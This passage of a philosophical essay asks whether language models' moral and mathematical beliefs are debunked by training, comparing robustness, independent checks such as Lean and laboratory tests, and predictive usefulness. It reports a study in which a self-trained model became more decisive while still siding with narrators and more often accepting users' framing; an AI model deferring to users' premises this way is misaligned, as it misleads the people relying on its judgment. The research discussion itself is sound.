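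Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue against the principle itself. They ask how anyone could know that their moral beliefs are safe. A person might reason that promises create obligations in all nearby worlds, and that people believe this in all nearby worlds. The first premise is itself a moral belief. If the evolutionary story undermines that belief, it also undermines the conclusion that the belief is safe, so the debunker can accept a weak form of Modal Security and keep the debunking argument. A stronger form would require positive evidence that the belief is unsafe, but it gets ordinary cases wrong. Suppose Norma believes Abe's statement that worms are insects only because Ben vouched for Abe. A trustworthy person then tells her that Ben is unreliable. Norma should give up the belief, although she has no evidence that Abe is unreliable.

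I find the example of Norma convincing, and it suggests that Modal Security cannot block debunking by itself.

To succeed, the debunker still has to defend the claim that a belief is undermined when it has no explanatory connection to the facts it is about. That claim threatens mathematics as well. If numbers are abstract objects, they do not explain anyone's beliefs about them, and Korman and Locke say that their objections seem to apply equally to philosophers who defend mathematical knowledge without such a connection. The claim does not threaten physics or medicine in this way, since planets and tumours help explain what people believe about them. So whichever side is right about Modal Security, debunking seems to undermine both realist morality and realist mathematics, or neither.

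Woods (2018) disagrees in *Mathematics, Morality, and Self-Effacement*. He reads arguments like Harman's as shifting the burden of proof, so that we need additional reasons to keep our moral beliefs. Mathematical and logical beliefs are protected because nobody can construct the sceptical argument without relying on mathematics and logic. This protects the arithmetic an engineer uses to calculate a loss. It gives less protection to a model's own arithmetic, because the engineer can distrust the model while trusting a calculator, and it is hard to see how it would protect the axiom of choice.

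### Survival and suffering as third factors

Some realists accept that moral facts have no influence on our beliefs and look for a third factor that explains both. David Enoch starts from the premise that survival is good. Korman and Locke set out an argument of this kind about feeding one's children:

1. Survival is good, and feeding children helps them survive, so feeding them is good. Food could not easily have failed to nourish them, so this is true in all nearby worlds.
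2. Parents who believed that feeding their children was good left more descendants. Evolution would have favoured this belief in all nearby worlds too.
3. So in all nearby worlds people have the belief and it is true, which makes it safe.

The third factor is that feeding children helps them survive. Erik Wielenberg gives a similar account of rights, on which the mental capacities that lead creatures to believe they have rights also give them those rights.

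Third-factor theorists rely on the belief that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in dispute. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, Korman and Locke remark that these theorists seem to beg the question, but in their 2020 paper they reject the charge. If we could not rely on any belief that an opponent disputes, a sceptic who disputed all our beliefs would leave us with none to rely on. Korman and Locke object instead that third-factor theorists have already conceded that moral facts do not explain moral beliefs, and that this concession undermines the premise about survival. Suppose Jack hears that someone has fired a proton through the chamber and infers, without looking, that there is a streak. He is still relying on the Martians, even though the proton explains both the streak and his belief.

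*What's the coincidence in debunking?* adds that a match can be a coincidence even when it has a common explanation. For example, a storm might delay my train and drive an old friend off the street, so that we meet in a café. The storm explains why each of us is there, but our meeting is still a coincidence. Survival may be like the storm, since it leads to the belief through natural selection and to the goodness through a moral principle that had no part in the selection.

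Training alone cannot supply a third factor, because it rewards matching text, and nobody thinks that matching text makes an act right. Any link between a model's moral beliefs and the moral facts would have to come from the people who wrote the text. For example, cruelty causes suffering, which leads people to condemn it in writing, and a model learns to predict the condemnation. If suffering is also what makes cruelty wrong, it explains both the model's belief and the moral fact. But anyone can construct a link like this from their own moral premises. A defender of slavery who thought that social order was the highest good could use the same reasoning to vindicate a model trained on other defences of slavery. The account may explain how a model came to be right, but it can't help anyone decide which model is right.

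### Other seeds, mixtures, prompts and languages

Researchers can test how stable a model's beliefs are more directly than a person's, because they can retrain the model. Nearby cases include models trained with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and often the order of the training text, and models trained on a slightly different mixture of data. They also include the same model answering the same question reworded or in another language. If small changes like these often turn a right answer into a wrong one, the right answer was unsafe, meaning that it could easily have been wrong.

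By this standard, many mathematical answers are unsafe. The small model that could add single digits but not slightly larger numbers had an unsafe answer to 5 + 7, if 12 + 9 counts as a similar problem. Qwen3-4B's sums of ten-digit numbers are unsafe when the lower digits add up to a value near the threshold for a carry. Safety also depends on the data mixture. Krestnikov's models came to prefer a false rule of algebra once it was somewhat more common than the true one. "1 + 1 = 2" is much safer, because no realistic mixture contains nearly as many texts that contradict it.

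A belief can be false even if it could not easily have been different. Korman and Locke imagine a woman, Neora, who learns that she lives in a computer simulation. Its designers could create conscious inhabitants only by making them believe in an all-powerful god. Neora's belief could not easily have been different, but this gives her no reason to think it is true. Likewise, if every training run produced a model that condemned cruelty, this would show only that the model's belief could not easily have been false if cruelty is wrong.

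Evidence that a belief could easily have been false does not always undermine it, either. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe someone who learns that a mad scientist rolled a die and would have put their brain in a vat if it had landed on anything but six. The die landed on six, so this person need not doubt that they have hands. Similarly, people who have checked a model's sums need not distrust those sums when they learn that another random seed would have produced a worse model.

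### How much moral answers vary

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 language models 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang leader. The researchers then changed the descriptions in three ways: they spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family or friends. Each model answered each version 60 times, with different question formats and the options in both orders. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the option that breaks the rule. Models that firmly followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

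In a smaller survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people also shifted towards breaking the rule:

| Change to the dilemma | Average shift among people |
|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 points |
| Suffering described vividly | 10.5 points |
| Strangers replaced with family or friends | 12.2 points |

These shifts measure unsafe belief only indirectly. People may owe more to their families, in which case a model that changes its answer is responding to a moral difference. A shift is stronger evidence of error when the new version only spells out a benefit that the original already implied. A shift also need not reverse a model's usual answer. For example, a model that breaks the rule in 20 percent of its replies might start to do so in 30 percent. But even the original 20 percent is a problem for a moral realist. If the dilemma has one right answer, some of the model's replies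 are wrong, although only the wording and chance varied between them.

The language of a question affects a model's moral judgments on some subjects and hardly at all on others. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, to rate how justifiable various acts are on a scale from 1 to 10. They asked each question ten times in each of the languages used in two international surveys, then combined the answers into a score for each country. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and similar acts almost everywhere, with very little variation, and more severely than the survey respondents did. Its scores for political violence varied more from country to country than the respondents' scores did.

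Vicario and colleagues note that when a question has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic, researchers treat differences between a model's answers in different languages as errors, whereas differences on moral questions might reflect the speakers' cultures. A moral realist has to treat contradictory moral answers as errors too, because if the wrongness of an act does not depend on anyone's attitudes, a model that condemns it in Polish and excuses it in Korean is wrong in one of those languages.

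Neither study tested models on whether cruelty is wrong, and it would be a mistake to judge that claim by the results for dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas that are hard to decide, and they cite earlier work in which models matched people's preferences when the moral choice was clear. Deciding a hard dilemma is more like adding ten-digit numbers than like judging that 1 + 1 = 2, which is the closer comparison for "cruelty is wrong". The consistent condemnation of bribery also suggests that a model's clearest moral judgements can stay the same when the language changes.

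### The five claims compared

The table below assumes that each claim is true, because a false belief is neither sensitive nor safe. It also assumes realism about both numbers and morality. Someone who thinks there are many equally real universes of sets, some with the axiom of choice and some without, would fill in the second row differently. The table treats the inverse-square law as a close approximation.

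| A model's belief | Sensitive on the standard semantics? | Sensitive if impossible worlds count? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes, automatically | No, unless Leng is right | Yes, unless much longer sums count as similar |
| The axiom of choice | Yes, automatically | Apparently not | Unclear: mathematicians might have settled on other axioms |
| The inverse-square law | Yes: different gravity would have led astronomers to write something else | Yes, for the same reason | Yes if learned from textbooks, but often not if learned from orbits alone |
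| Smoking causes cancer | Yes: researchers would have found no link | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, unless tobacco industry texts could easily have dominated the corpus |
| Cruelty is wrong | Yes, automatically | Apparently not | Probably, though answers to hard dilemmas often are not |

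## Independent checking as the difference

A calculator learned nothing from a model's training text, so it can independently confirm the model's sums, even if another training run would have got them wrong. Something that did not learn from that text can also check the model's proofs and physical predictions, but nothing like that seems able to check its moral claims. A debunker can therefore narrow the principle that threatened arithmetic: an origin that does not reward truth undercuts a concept unless an independent check has confirmed the answers the model gives when it uses the concept.

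### What makes a check independent

Asking the same model twice is a poor check, and so is asking another model trained on much the same text. An independent check has to pass three tests:

- Another mechanism. The check reaches its verdict in a different way from the model, so whatever led the model astray is unlikely to mislead the check as well.
- A possible no. The check could have returned the opposite answer. A program that approves everything confirms nothing.
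- A separate source. The check did not learn its verdict from the corpus. Otherwise a mistake that most writers shared could turn up in both places.

A small calculation shows how much independence is worth. Suppose a model answers yes-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time, and so does the check. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time. When they agree, the answer is right with probability

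0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

If the check only copies the model, agreement leaves the probability that the model's answer is correct at 0.9. If the check copies the model half the time and otherwise errs independently, agreement raises that probability to about 0.94.

A pocket calculator does well on all three tests. Its circuits apply fixed rules to binary digits, whereas Qwen3-4B estimates its carries from smoothly varying activations, so the two are unlikely to get the same sums wrong. The calculator shows a different total whenever the model gets a carry wrong. The engineers who designed the circuits learned arithmetic from books, some of which are in the corpus. But the circuits apply a few general rules to sums that appear in no book, and shopkeepers would have noticed long ago if the totals did not match their stock.

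A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. The cases below use a checker called Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives an example of how a check can fail. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless formal version that leaves out the word "positive" is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as a well-formed statement but reject any attempted proof of it. A rejection counts only against the proof, since a true theorem can have a bad proof. Refuting the theorem itself requires giving Lean a proof of its negation.

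A laboratory test shows whether a designed protein sticks to its target, and the result does not depend on what anyone has written about the protein.

### A published proof that failed

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that people can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all, and about 100 mathematicians needed some 15,000 pages to prove the list complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days.

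The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but Axiom also had to resolve 34 larger departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that John Walter's 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a claim that certain operations never lead outside a given collection. The claim fails for the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' project website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, confirms that the finished proof takes a different route from the published one.

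A model that had only learned to match the published record would have repeated Walter's argument. Lean could not accept that argument, however many books and papers relied on it, because no valid proof of the closure claim exists. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

### Nine fourths instead of two

In another case from 2026, OpenAI claimed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers expected it to be 2. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ operations. The exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can approach, and it cannot be below 2, since the answer has n² entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply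 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting large matrices into four blocks and applying his method repeatedly, first to the blocks and then inside each block, reduces the total to about n^2.81, because log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. By 2024 mathematicians had shown that the exponent is at most about 2.371.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in October 2026 that it is no higher, and another in November that it is no lower. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows therefore takes about 10⁹ operations, where many had hoped for 10⁸.

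OpenAI's argument for the October result established the bound without constructing an algorithm, and outside researchers confirmed the result by constructing explicit ones. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an algorithm that reduces the number of block multiplications, as Strassen's did, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave another. Pass started from a construction in OpenAI's paper, so his proof is not wholly separate from it. However, anyone can in principle check an explicit algorithm, regardless of its origin, by multiplying it out and seeing whether it gives the right entries.

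The November result was checked with Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the auditing group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through two checkers written in different programming languages. Using two makes sense because a fault in one checker would probably not appear in another that shares none of its code. Xena mentions a past bug in Lean that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs.

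Mathematicians had only conjectured that the exponent was 2, so the model did not contradict anything they thought they had proved. But a model that merely repeated its sources would have been more likely to answer 2. Our reasons for accepting 9/4 also don't depend on the model's training. Even if the model had found the proof by rolling dice, we would have just as much reason to believe the result once Lean had checked it. We don't have this assurance about the model's unchecked mathematics. OpenAI's October collection held 722 papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

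### Proteins that did not bind

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. The model designed their shapes, and specialised programs then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The technology desk of the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reports the results in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built to design proteins, had reported 19 percent. In a second experiment, the model rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies. Of the 182 new sequences, 128 bound, though this task is easier because it starts from existing proteins.

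Software had picked out all 322 designs as promising, but nearly nine in ten failed, and no amount of confident text could have changed that result. A random small protein would almost never stick to a chosen target, so the 35 successes are strong evidence that the model had learned something true about how proteins fit together. The experiment therefore showed both that the model's concepts track the facts and how often they fail to.

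On a benchmark run entirely on computers, a newer OpenAI model scored 43.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. This is a weaker check than a laboratory test, because trained software predicts whether each design would fold as intended, and that software may make the same errors as the model that produced the design.

The claim that smoking causes cancer has passed similar checks. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began to follow tens of thousands of British doctors and record their causes of death. The smokers could have turned out to be as healthy as the non-smokers.

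### What the checks take for granted

A proof checker shows that a theorem follows from certain axioms but cannot show that the axioms are true. Maier reports that the check on 9/4 allows only Lean's three standard axioms. One of them is a form of the axiom of choice. Lean can therefore derive the axiom of choice in a few lines, but the derivation assumes what it is supposed to confirm.

It is hard to see what other check the axiom of choice could fail. One of its odd consequences is that someone could in theory divide a solid ball into a handful of pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians find this surprising but keep the axiom. A contradiction would be worse, but Gödel proved that if adding the axiom to the others led to a contradiction, the others would already lead to one without it, so the contradiction would not count against the axiom of choice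 in particular.

The claim that 1 + 1 = 2 is better supported because people can also test it with pebbles. A strict realist will object, as Clarke-Doane does about the lions, that pebbles only confirm truths about pebbles. But those are the truths we rely on when we use a model's sums. There is no comparable test for the axiom of choice, so a debunker who exempts only the concepts that have passed independent checks does not exempt all of mathematics.

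A checker also does not test whether definitions are right. Xena reports that the formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit into no infinite family. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through. If Axiom had defined one of these groups wrongly, the real group would have been missing from the list, and Lean would have accepted no proof that the list was complete. A definition of "simple" that left out some simple groups would be more dangerous, because it would make the theorem easier to prove. Somebody has to read that definition and check that it is right.

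All of these checks also rely on human faculties. We have to see the calculator's display and remember what it showed. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the philosopher William Alston asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious method is to look at its record, such as the many occasions when somebody seemed to see a tree and there was a tree. But to find out that there was a tree, they had to look again, touch it or listen to somebody else. Such an argument is epistemically circular, which means that people can be justified in accepting its premises only if the faculty in question is already trustworthy. It does not strictly assume its conclusion, because its premises are about trees, and Alston thought it could still support that conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. But he recognized that a crystal-ball gazer could defend the ball's reliability by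 the same method.

The debunker therefore can't require a check that is independent of everything, for the reason Vavova gave against No Good. It is more reasonable to require a check that is independent of the model's training. Our eyesight meets that requirement, but our moral judgement largely meets it too, since we didn't learn to hate cruelty by minimising an error score on text.

The debunker should require that independent checks confirm a fair sample of the claims in a domain, not every claim. Much of what a model can tell us about the ancient world comes from texts that historians also rely on, and often no other evidence is available. For example, only written sources report that Caesar crossed the Rubicon in January of 49 BC. Historians trust such reports partly because coins, inscriptions and ruins have confirmed other claims by the same writers. Independent checks have confirmed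 a fair sample of historical claims in this way, and the debunker argues that they have not done the same for moral claims.

### Reflection as a check on moral beliefs

FitzPatrick thinks people already have such a check in careful moral reflection. On his view, as McKay presents it, evolution supplied the raw materials for moral thought, but training and argument allow people to think by standards of their own, as mathematicians do. In his example of the Taliban's treatment of girls, people grasp that the practice is wrong because it is cruel and demeaning and deprives the girls of important human goods on arbitrary grounds.

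McKay replies, much as Street did, that reflection has to start from evolved intuitions and so inherits their faults. Computer scientists call this problem "garbage in, garbage out". McKay imagines a scientist whose incompetent assistants have handed over inaccurate measurements. One assistant says, plainly wrongly, that careful reflection on the data will lead to the right conclusions. The scientist might still learn something from the data by using knowledge from another source, but McKay argues that ethics has no such independent source, since all moral thinking depends on moral intuition. FitzPatrick has objected that McKay is assuming our moral beliefs are garbage. McKay answers that the argument's premise is only that the starting points are probably misleading, and its conclusion is that the beliefs built on them are too.

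I think McKay is right about shared errors but not about scattered ones. If 101 measurements are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Reflection that compares many intuitions could improve on them in the same way, but it could not correct a bias they all shared, such as one that natural selection gave to the whole species. So McKay's reply succeeds only if the evolutionary argument has already shown that our intuitions share a bias.

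McKay also considers the suggestion, from the philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, that "cruelty is wrong" is a conceptual truth. If so, people could confirm it by understanding the words, without relying on moral intuition. McKay compares it with the claim that a mermaid has a tail, which is true by definition whether or not mermaids exist. If wrongness is part of the meaning of "cruelty", we still need to know whether any act is cruel in that sense. Otherwise, the definition does not establish that cruelty is wrong. Lean would not help, because it could derive "cruelty is wrong" from a definition that included wrongness, just as it can derive the axiom of choice from itself.

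How well human reflection works as a check depends on the debunker's complaint. If the complaint is that next-word training garbles moral knowledge that the writers of the training text had, a thoughtful person who reads the model's answers is a good check, because people reach moral verdicts differently from a language model and often disagree with it. They learned their morality partly from books but also from being hurt, comforted and told off. If the complaint is that the writers never had moral knowledge, human reflection can't answer it, because the complaint applies to human reflection too. The debunker can then point to a real difference between ethics and perception. Someone who doubts that they are seeing a tree can touch it or photograph it. These checks all rely on perception, but each could contradict the others, and it is unclear what could contradict moral intuition from outside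 in the same way.

### Rewarding a model for its own moral arguments

If human reflection is too close to what it is supposed to check, developers might hope a model could do better by arguing with itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026). They took dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and had a small Gemma model argue each one from an assigned ethical theory. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, then compared every pair in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

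The researchers used one check that was independent of the model. A larger model translated each dilemma into logical formulas, with P for the situation and D₁ and D₂ for the two duties, and a logic solver tested three things:

- P and D₁ can both hold.
- P and D₂ can both hold.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold together.

The solver passed 156 of 185 candidate dilemmas and rejected 29. In each case that passed, either duty could be fulfilled but not both. The solver uses fixed rules and learned nothing from novels. But it confirmed only that the duties conflict. The formulas could not express that one duty outweighs another, which is usually what people want to know about a dilemma.

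The model itself decided which arguments were better. Where people strongly preferred one of two arguments and the model gave the same answer whichever argument came first, it agreed with them 93 percent of the time. Afterwards the researchers tested the trained model on other material.

| What they measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
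| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive but no harder to sway. It still sided with whoever was telling the story in nearly half the stories, and it accepted users' assumptions more often than before. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the premise that is easiest to find, which is the one in the prompt. They trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once, so the exact figures may not hold for other models. The lower score on the fables is also hard to interpret as a loss of moral insight, because the answer key is just the traditional moral.

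In this experiment the same network wrote the moral arguments and judged them, so both roles shared any bias it had. As a judge, it could reject a badly argued case, but unlike a proof checker, it had no independent grounds for rejecting a well-argued case that started from a false premise.

### A moral discovery that went against the corpus

The exponent of matrix multiplication gives some idea of what a moral counterpart would need. Suppose developers trained a model only on texts written before 1700, nearly all of which accepted slavery or did not mention it, and the model concluded that slavery is wrong. This conclusion would depart from its training texts more sharply than the exponent of 9/4 did, and many people today would say it was right.

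Some of the model's reasons could be checked independently. Defenders of slavery often claimed that the people they enslaved were incapable of learning or of governing themselves. Anyone could have tested that claim, and it was false. Much moral argument depends on similar factual claims, about who can suffer or what a punishment does to people. A model can disagree with its corpus about these claims, and ordinary evidence can show that the model is right. The debunker's principle therefore doesn't apply to everything that goes into a moral judgement.

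It does reach the remaining premise, that it is wrong to own people who can suffer and make their own choices. Modern readers would confirm this premise, and they did not learn their morality from a corpus that stops in 1700. Their agreement answers someone who thinks that training alone spoiled the concept, but someone who distrusts human morality will want confirmation that doesn't come from humans. Another model trained on the texts of a different civilisation would not provide it, because humans wrote those too. Showing that the model's principles fit together well would not be enough either, since a slaveholder's principles might also fit together well.

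The check on 9/4 was so convincing because everyone knew beforehand that it would fail if a step did not follow from the ones before it. A comparable moral check would need an outcome that both the debunker and the realist would accept, beforehand, as showing that owning people is permissible. Nobody has described such an outcome, or one that would show the axiom of choice in particular to be false, yet most mathematicians use the axiom without hesitation.

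## Usefulness for prediction as the difference

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman contrasted physics with ethics. He used the point that people believe in protons, which nobody has ever seen, because protons help explain what people do see. A physicist looks into a cloud chamber, sees a vapour trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat and thinks, "That's wrong." Harman counts both thoughts as observations. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he uses "observation" to mean an immediate judgement that involves no conscious reasoning. Both thoughts depend on what the observer already believes, since a person who knew no physics would see only a streak.

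We mention the proton to explain the physicist's thought, because the proton left the trail. To explain the passer-by's thought, we mention the children, the cat, the fire and the passer-by's upbringing, and adding that the act really was wrong seems to explain nothing further.

A debunker can argue that an origin that does not reward truth undercuts a concept unless we need the concept to explain or predict what happens. This exception is broader than one for independently checked concepts, because it could cover a claim that nobody can check in isolation, if the claim belongs to a theory that predicts well.

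### Whether wrongness explains anything

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the 1980s that moral facts explain a good deal. Harman's claim is broad, so a single counterexample would refute it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* presents Sturgeon's point as that any moral belief, or any observation at all, would be enough if moral facts help explain it. His best-known proposed example is that Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved.

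Sturgeon also disputes the example of the cat. In his view, the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. According to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), for the act not to have been wrong, the children would have had to do something else, such as pet the cat, and then nobody would have thought it wrong. So the passer-by's belief does depend on the wrongness of the act.

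A witch-hunter can pass this test too. Suppose a court convicts a woman because she muttered at a neighbour's cow. The witch-hunter says that muttering at cows is part of what makes someone a witch, so if she had not been a witch, she would not have muttered, and the court would have acquitted her. The test relies on a background theory about what makes someone a witch, or an act wrong, and a false theory works as well as a true one. Physicists also rely on a background theory, as Sturgeon can reply, but they use theirs to predict things that have nothing to do with anyone's opinion of protons.

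Sturgeon expected Harman to reply that the moral facts are irrelevant, because Hitler's hatred, beliefs and ambitions explain what he did without any mention of depravity. But the same reasoning may also count against the concept of health, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) compares with goodness. Nobody can see health directly, but food and disease affect it, and energy and long life usually result from it. Cornell realists, including Sturgeon, think goodness works the same way, with honesty and pleasure among its causes and human flourishing and political peace among its effects. A complete description of a patient's cells would make the word "healthy" unnecessary, but doctors don't have such a description, and they predict recoveries better with the word than without it. So it is fairer to ask whether the concept of wrongness helps someone who knows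 only some of the other facts make predictions than whether it adds anything to a complete account of them.

### Doing physics without numbers

Numbers leave no vapour trails either, but scientists use them constantly. In the 1960s and 1970s, W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam developed this observation into an argument for believing in mathematical objects:

1. We should believe in whatever our best scientific theories cannot do without.
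2. Those theories cannot do without numbers, functions and sets.
3. So we should believe in numbers, functions and sets.

The usual argument for step 1 is that evidence confirms a theory as a whole. When a planet appears where the inverse-square law predicted, the observation supports the mathematics used in the calculation as well as the physics.

Hartry Field attacked step 2 in *Science Without Numbers* (1980) by rewriting Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. The statement that one planet is twice as far from the sun as another seems to relate the planets to the number 2. Field would replace it with a statement about points in space. If the two planets are in line with the sun, the nearer one lies between the sun and the farther one, and is equally far from both. This uses only the relations "between" and "as far as", and Field rewrote the theory with relations of this kind. He also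 argued that mathematics is conservative, which means that adding it to a number-free theory never yields a conclusion about physical things that did not already follow from that theory. On this view mathematics makes the reasoning shorter, and it could do so even if there were no numbers.

Critics object that Field's theory needs as many points of space as there are real numbers, so it hardly reduces the number of things we have to assume exist. David Malament added that the method does not extend in any obvious way to quantum mechanics. Nobody has rewritten all of modern physics as Field rewrote Newton's theory, so step 2 is still defensible.

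Alan Baker tried to strengthen the argument with a case in which mathematics itself seems to explain a biological fact. Some North American cicadas live underground for 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers, and then emerge together. Suppose a predator becomes abundant every four years. Cicadas with a 12-year cycle could meet it every time they emerged, whereas cicadas with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once in 52 years. A theorem about prime numbers then helps explain why these life cycles evolved.

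Biologists have a rival explanation, in which the long cycles arose through developmental delays, often of four years. There is also no fossil evidence that the predators had cycles. Some philosophers accept the predator explanation but restate it without numbers, saying that the insects' periods rarely overlap with others. Baker replies that this version is less general. Their disagreement resembles the one about the lions behind the bushes. Even if Baker is right, Clarke-Doane's distinction between justifying a belief and explaining its reliability still applies.

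The argument also leaves much of mathematics without support. Science needs arithmetic and calculus, but Quine regarded higher set theory as recreation. The axiom of choice is a clear example. Gödel's work implies that adding it to the other standard axioms doesn't let mathematicians prove any new statements about whole numbers. When a computer predicts a planet's position, it calculates digits from other digits by fixed rules, so no such prediction depends on the axiom. Physicists may find the axiom convenient in their proofs, but a debunker who exempts only what prediction requires has no reason to exempt it.

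### Needing moral truths in order to decide

David Enoch accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that moral truths explain nothing we observe, but he argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that we need them to deliberate. Someone deciding whether to become a lawyer or a nurse is trying to find out which choice makes more sense, not just waiting to see which desire turns out to be stronger. This presupposes that there is an answer. People cannot give up deliberating any more than they can give up explaining. Enoch argues that if we may believe in electrons because explanation requires them, we may also believe in truths about what we should do because deliberation requires those.

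The main objection is that needing a belief is not evidence for it. A climber who has to leap over a crevasse may jump better if they believe they will make it, but that benefit is not evidence that the crevasse is narrow enough to jump. Enoch answers that inference to the best explanation faces the same objection. The world might have been inexplicable, so our need for explanations does not guarantee that the best one is true. We trust the best explanation because we cannot avoid trying to explain things.

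The two still differ, because an explanation that mentions electrons yields predictions that can fail. A person who decides to become a nurse may be disappointed, but no result would show that there was no truth about what to do. Enoch's argument is also too general to support any particular moral belief. Deliberation may require that some answers are better than others, but it doesn't settle which ones, since people who think cruelty is admirable also deliberate.

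A trained model might not need moral truths even for this. A chess program compares moves by expected score and picks the one with the highest, without any assumption that winning matters. Enoch could say that this is calculation, not deliberation. But then the argument would show only that deliberators need moral truths, and we would have to find out whether a given model deliberates before we could apply the argument to its concepts.

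### Predicting the text and predicting the event

A language model can predict what people will write, which is what the training loss measures, or predict the events they write about. A concept might help with one kind of prediction and not the other.

The toy table below gives a model one yes-or-no question of each kind for four concepts. Without the concept, the model can only guess, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. With the concept, it is right a certain proportion of the time, p. Removing the concept therefore costs

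1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The values of p are invented.

| Concept removed | Question about the text | Cost | Question about the event | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Does the textbook say the scale tips left? (p = 0.99) | 0.92 bits | Does the scale tip left? (p = 0.99) | 0.92 bits |
| Cause | Does the journal say the drug works? (p = 0.9) | 0.53 bits | Do more patients recover if doctors give them the drug? (p = 0.8) | 0.28 bits |
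| Witch | Does the trial record say she is guilty? (p = 0.9) | 0.53 bits | Does the cow die after she curses it? (p = 0.5) | 0 bits |
| Wrong | Does the newspaper condemn the act? (p = 0.9) | 0.53 bits | Disputed | Disputed |

Training on text rewards a model only for the first kind of answer, for which "witch" is just as useful as "cause". So helping a model predict text cannot vindicate a concept. Nor is a concept shown to be empty when a model predicts equally well without it. The transformer trained on orbits predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without having learned Newton's law, because predicting positions was all it had to do. A fair test of a concept has to cover many kinds of event.

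We should also count only the events that a concept predicts better than a description of who believes what. For example, courts hanged people as witches, and the concept "witch" would help a model predict those hangings. But the concept "person whom the neighbours think is a witch" would predict them just as well, so we should not count them.

Debunkers think that "wrong", like "witch", helps with prediction only because people have beliefs about it. It helps predict protests, prison sentences and apologies, but these happen because people *think* something is wrong. When events don't depend on moral opinions, other concepts seem to be enough to predict them. For example, a slaveholding society has to spend heavily on guards and fear revolts even if everyone in power approves of slavery. We can predict this from the fact that people hate being enslaved.

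A realist like Sturgeon would say that "wrong" is closer to "mass", or at least to "healthy", in how useful it is for prediction. Slavery, rigged courts and forced marriage have little in common physically, but all of them cause resentment and need force to sustain them. On this view, someone who groups them as unjust can predict the effects of a new unjust arrangement. If so, a model without the concept would have to learn about each kind of injustice separately.

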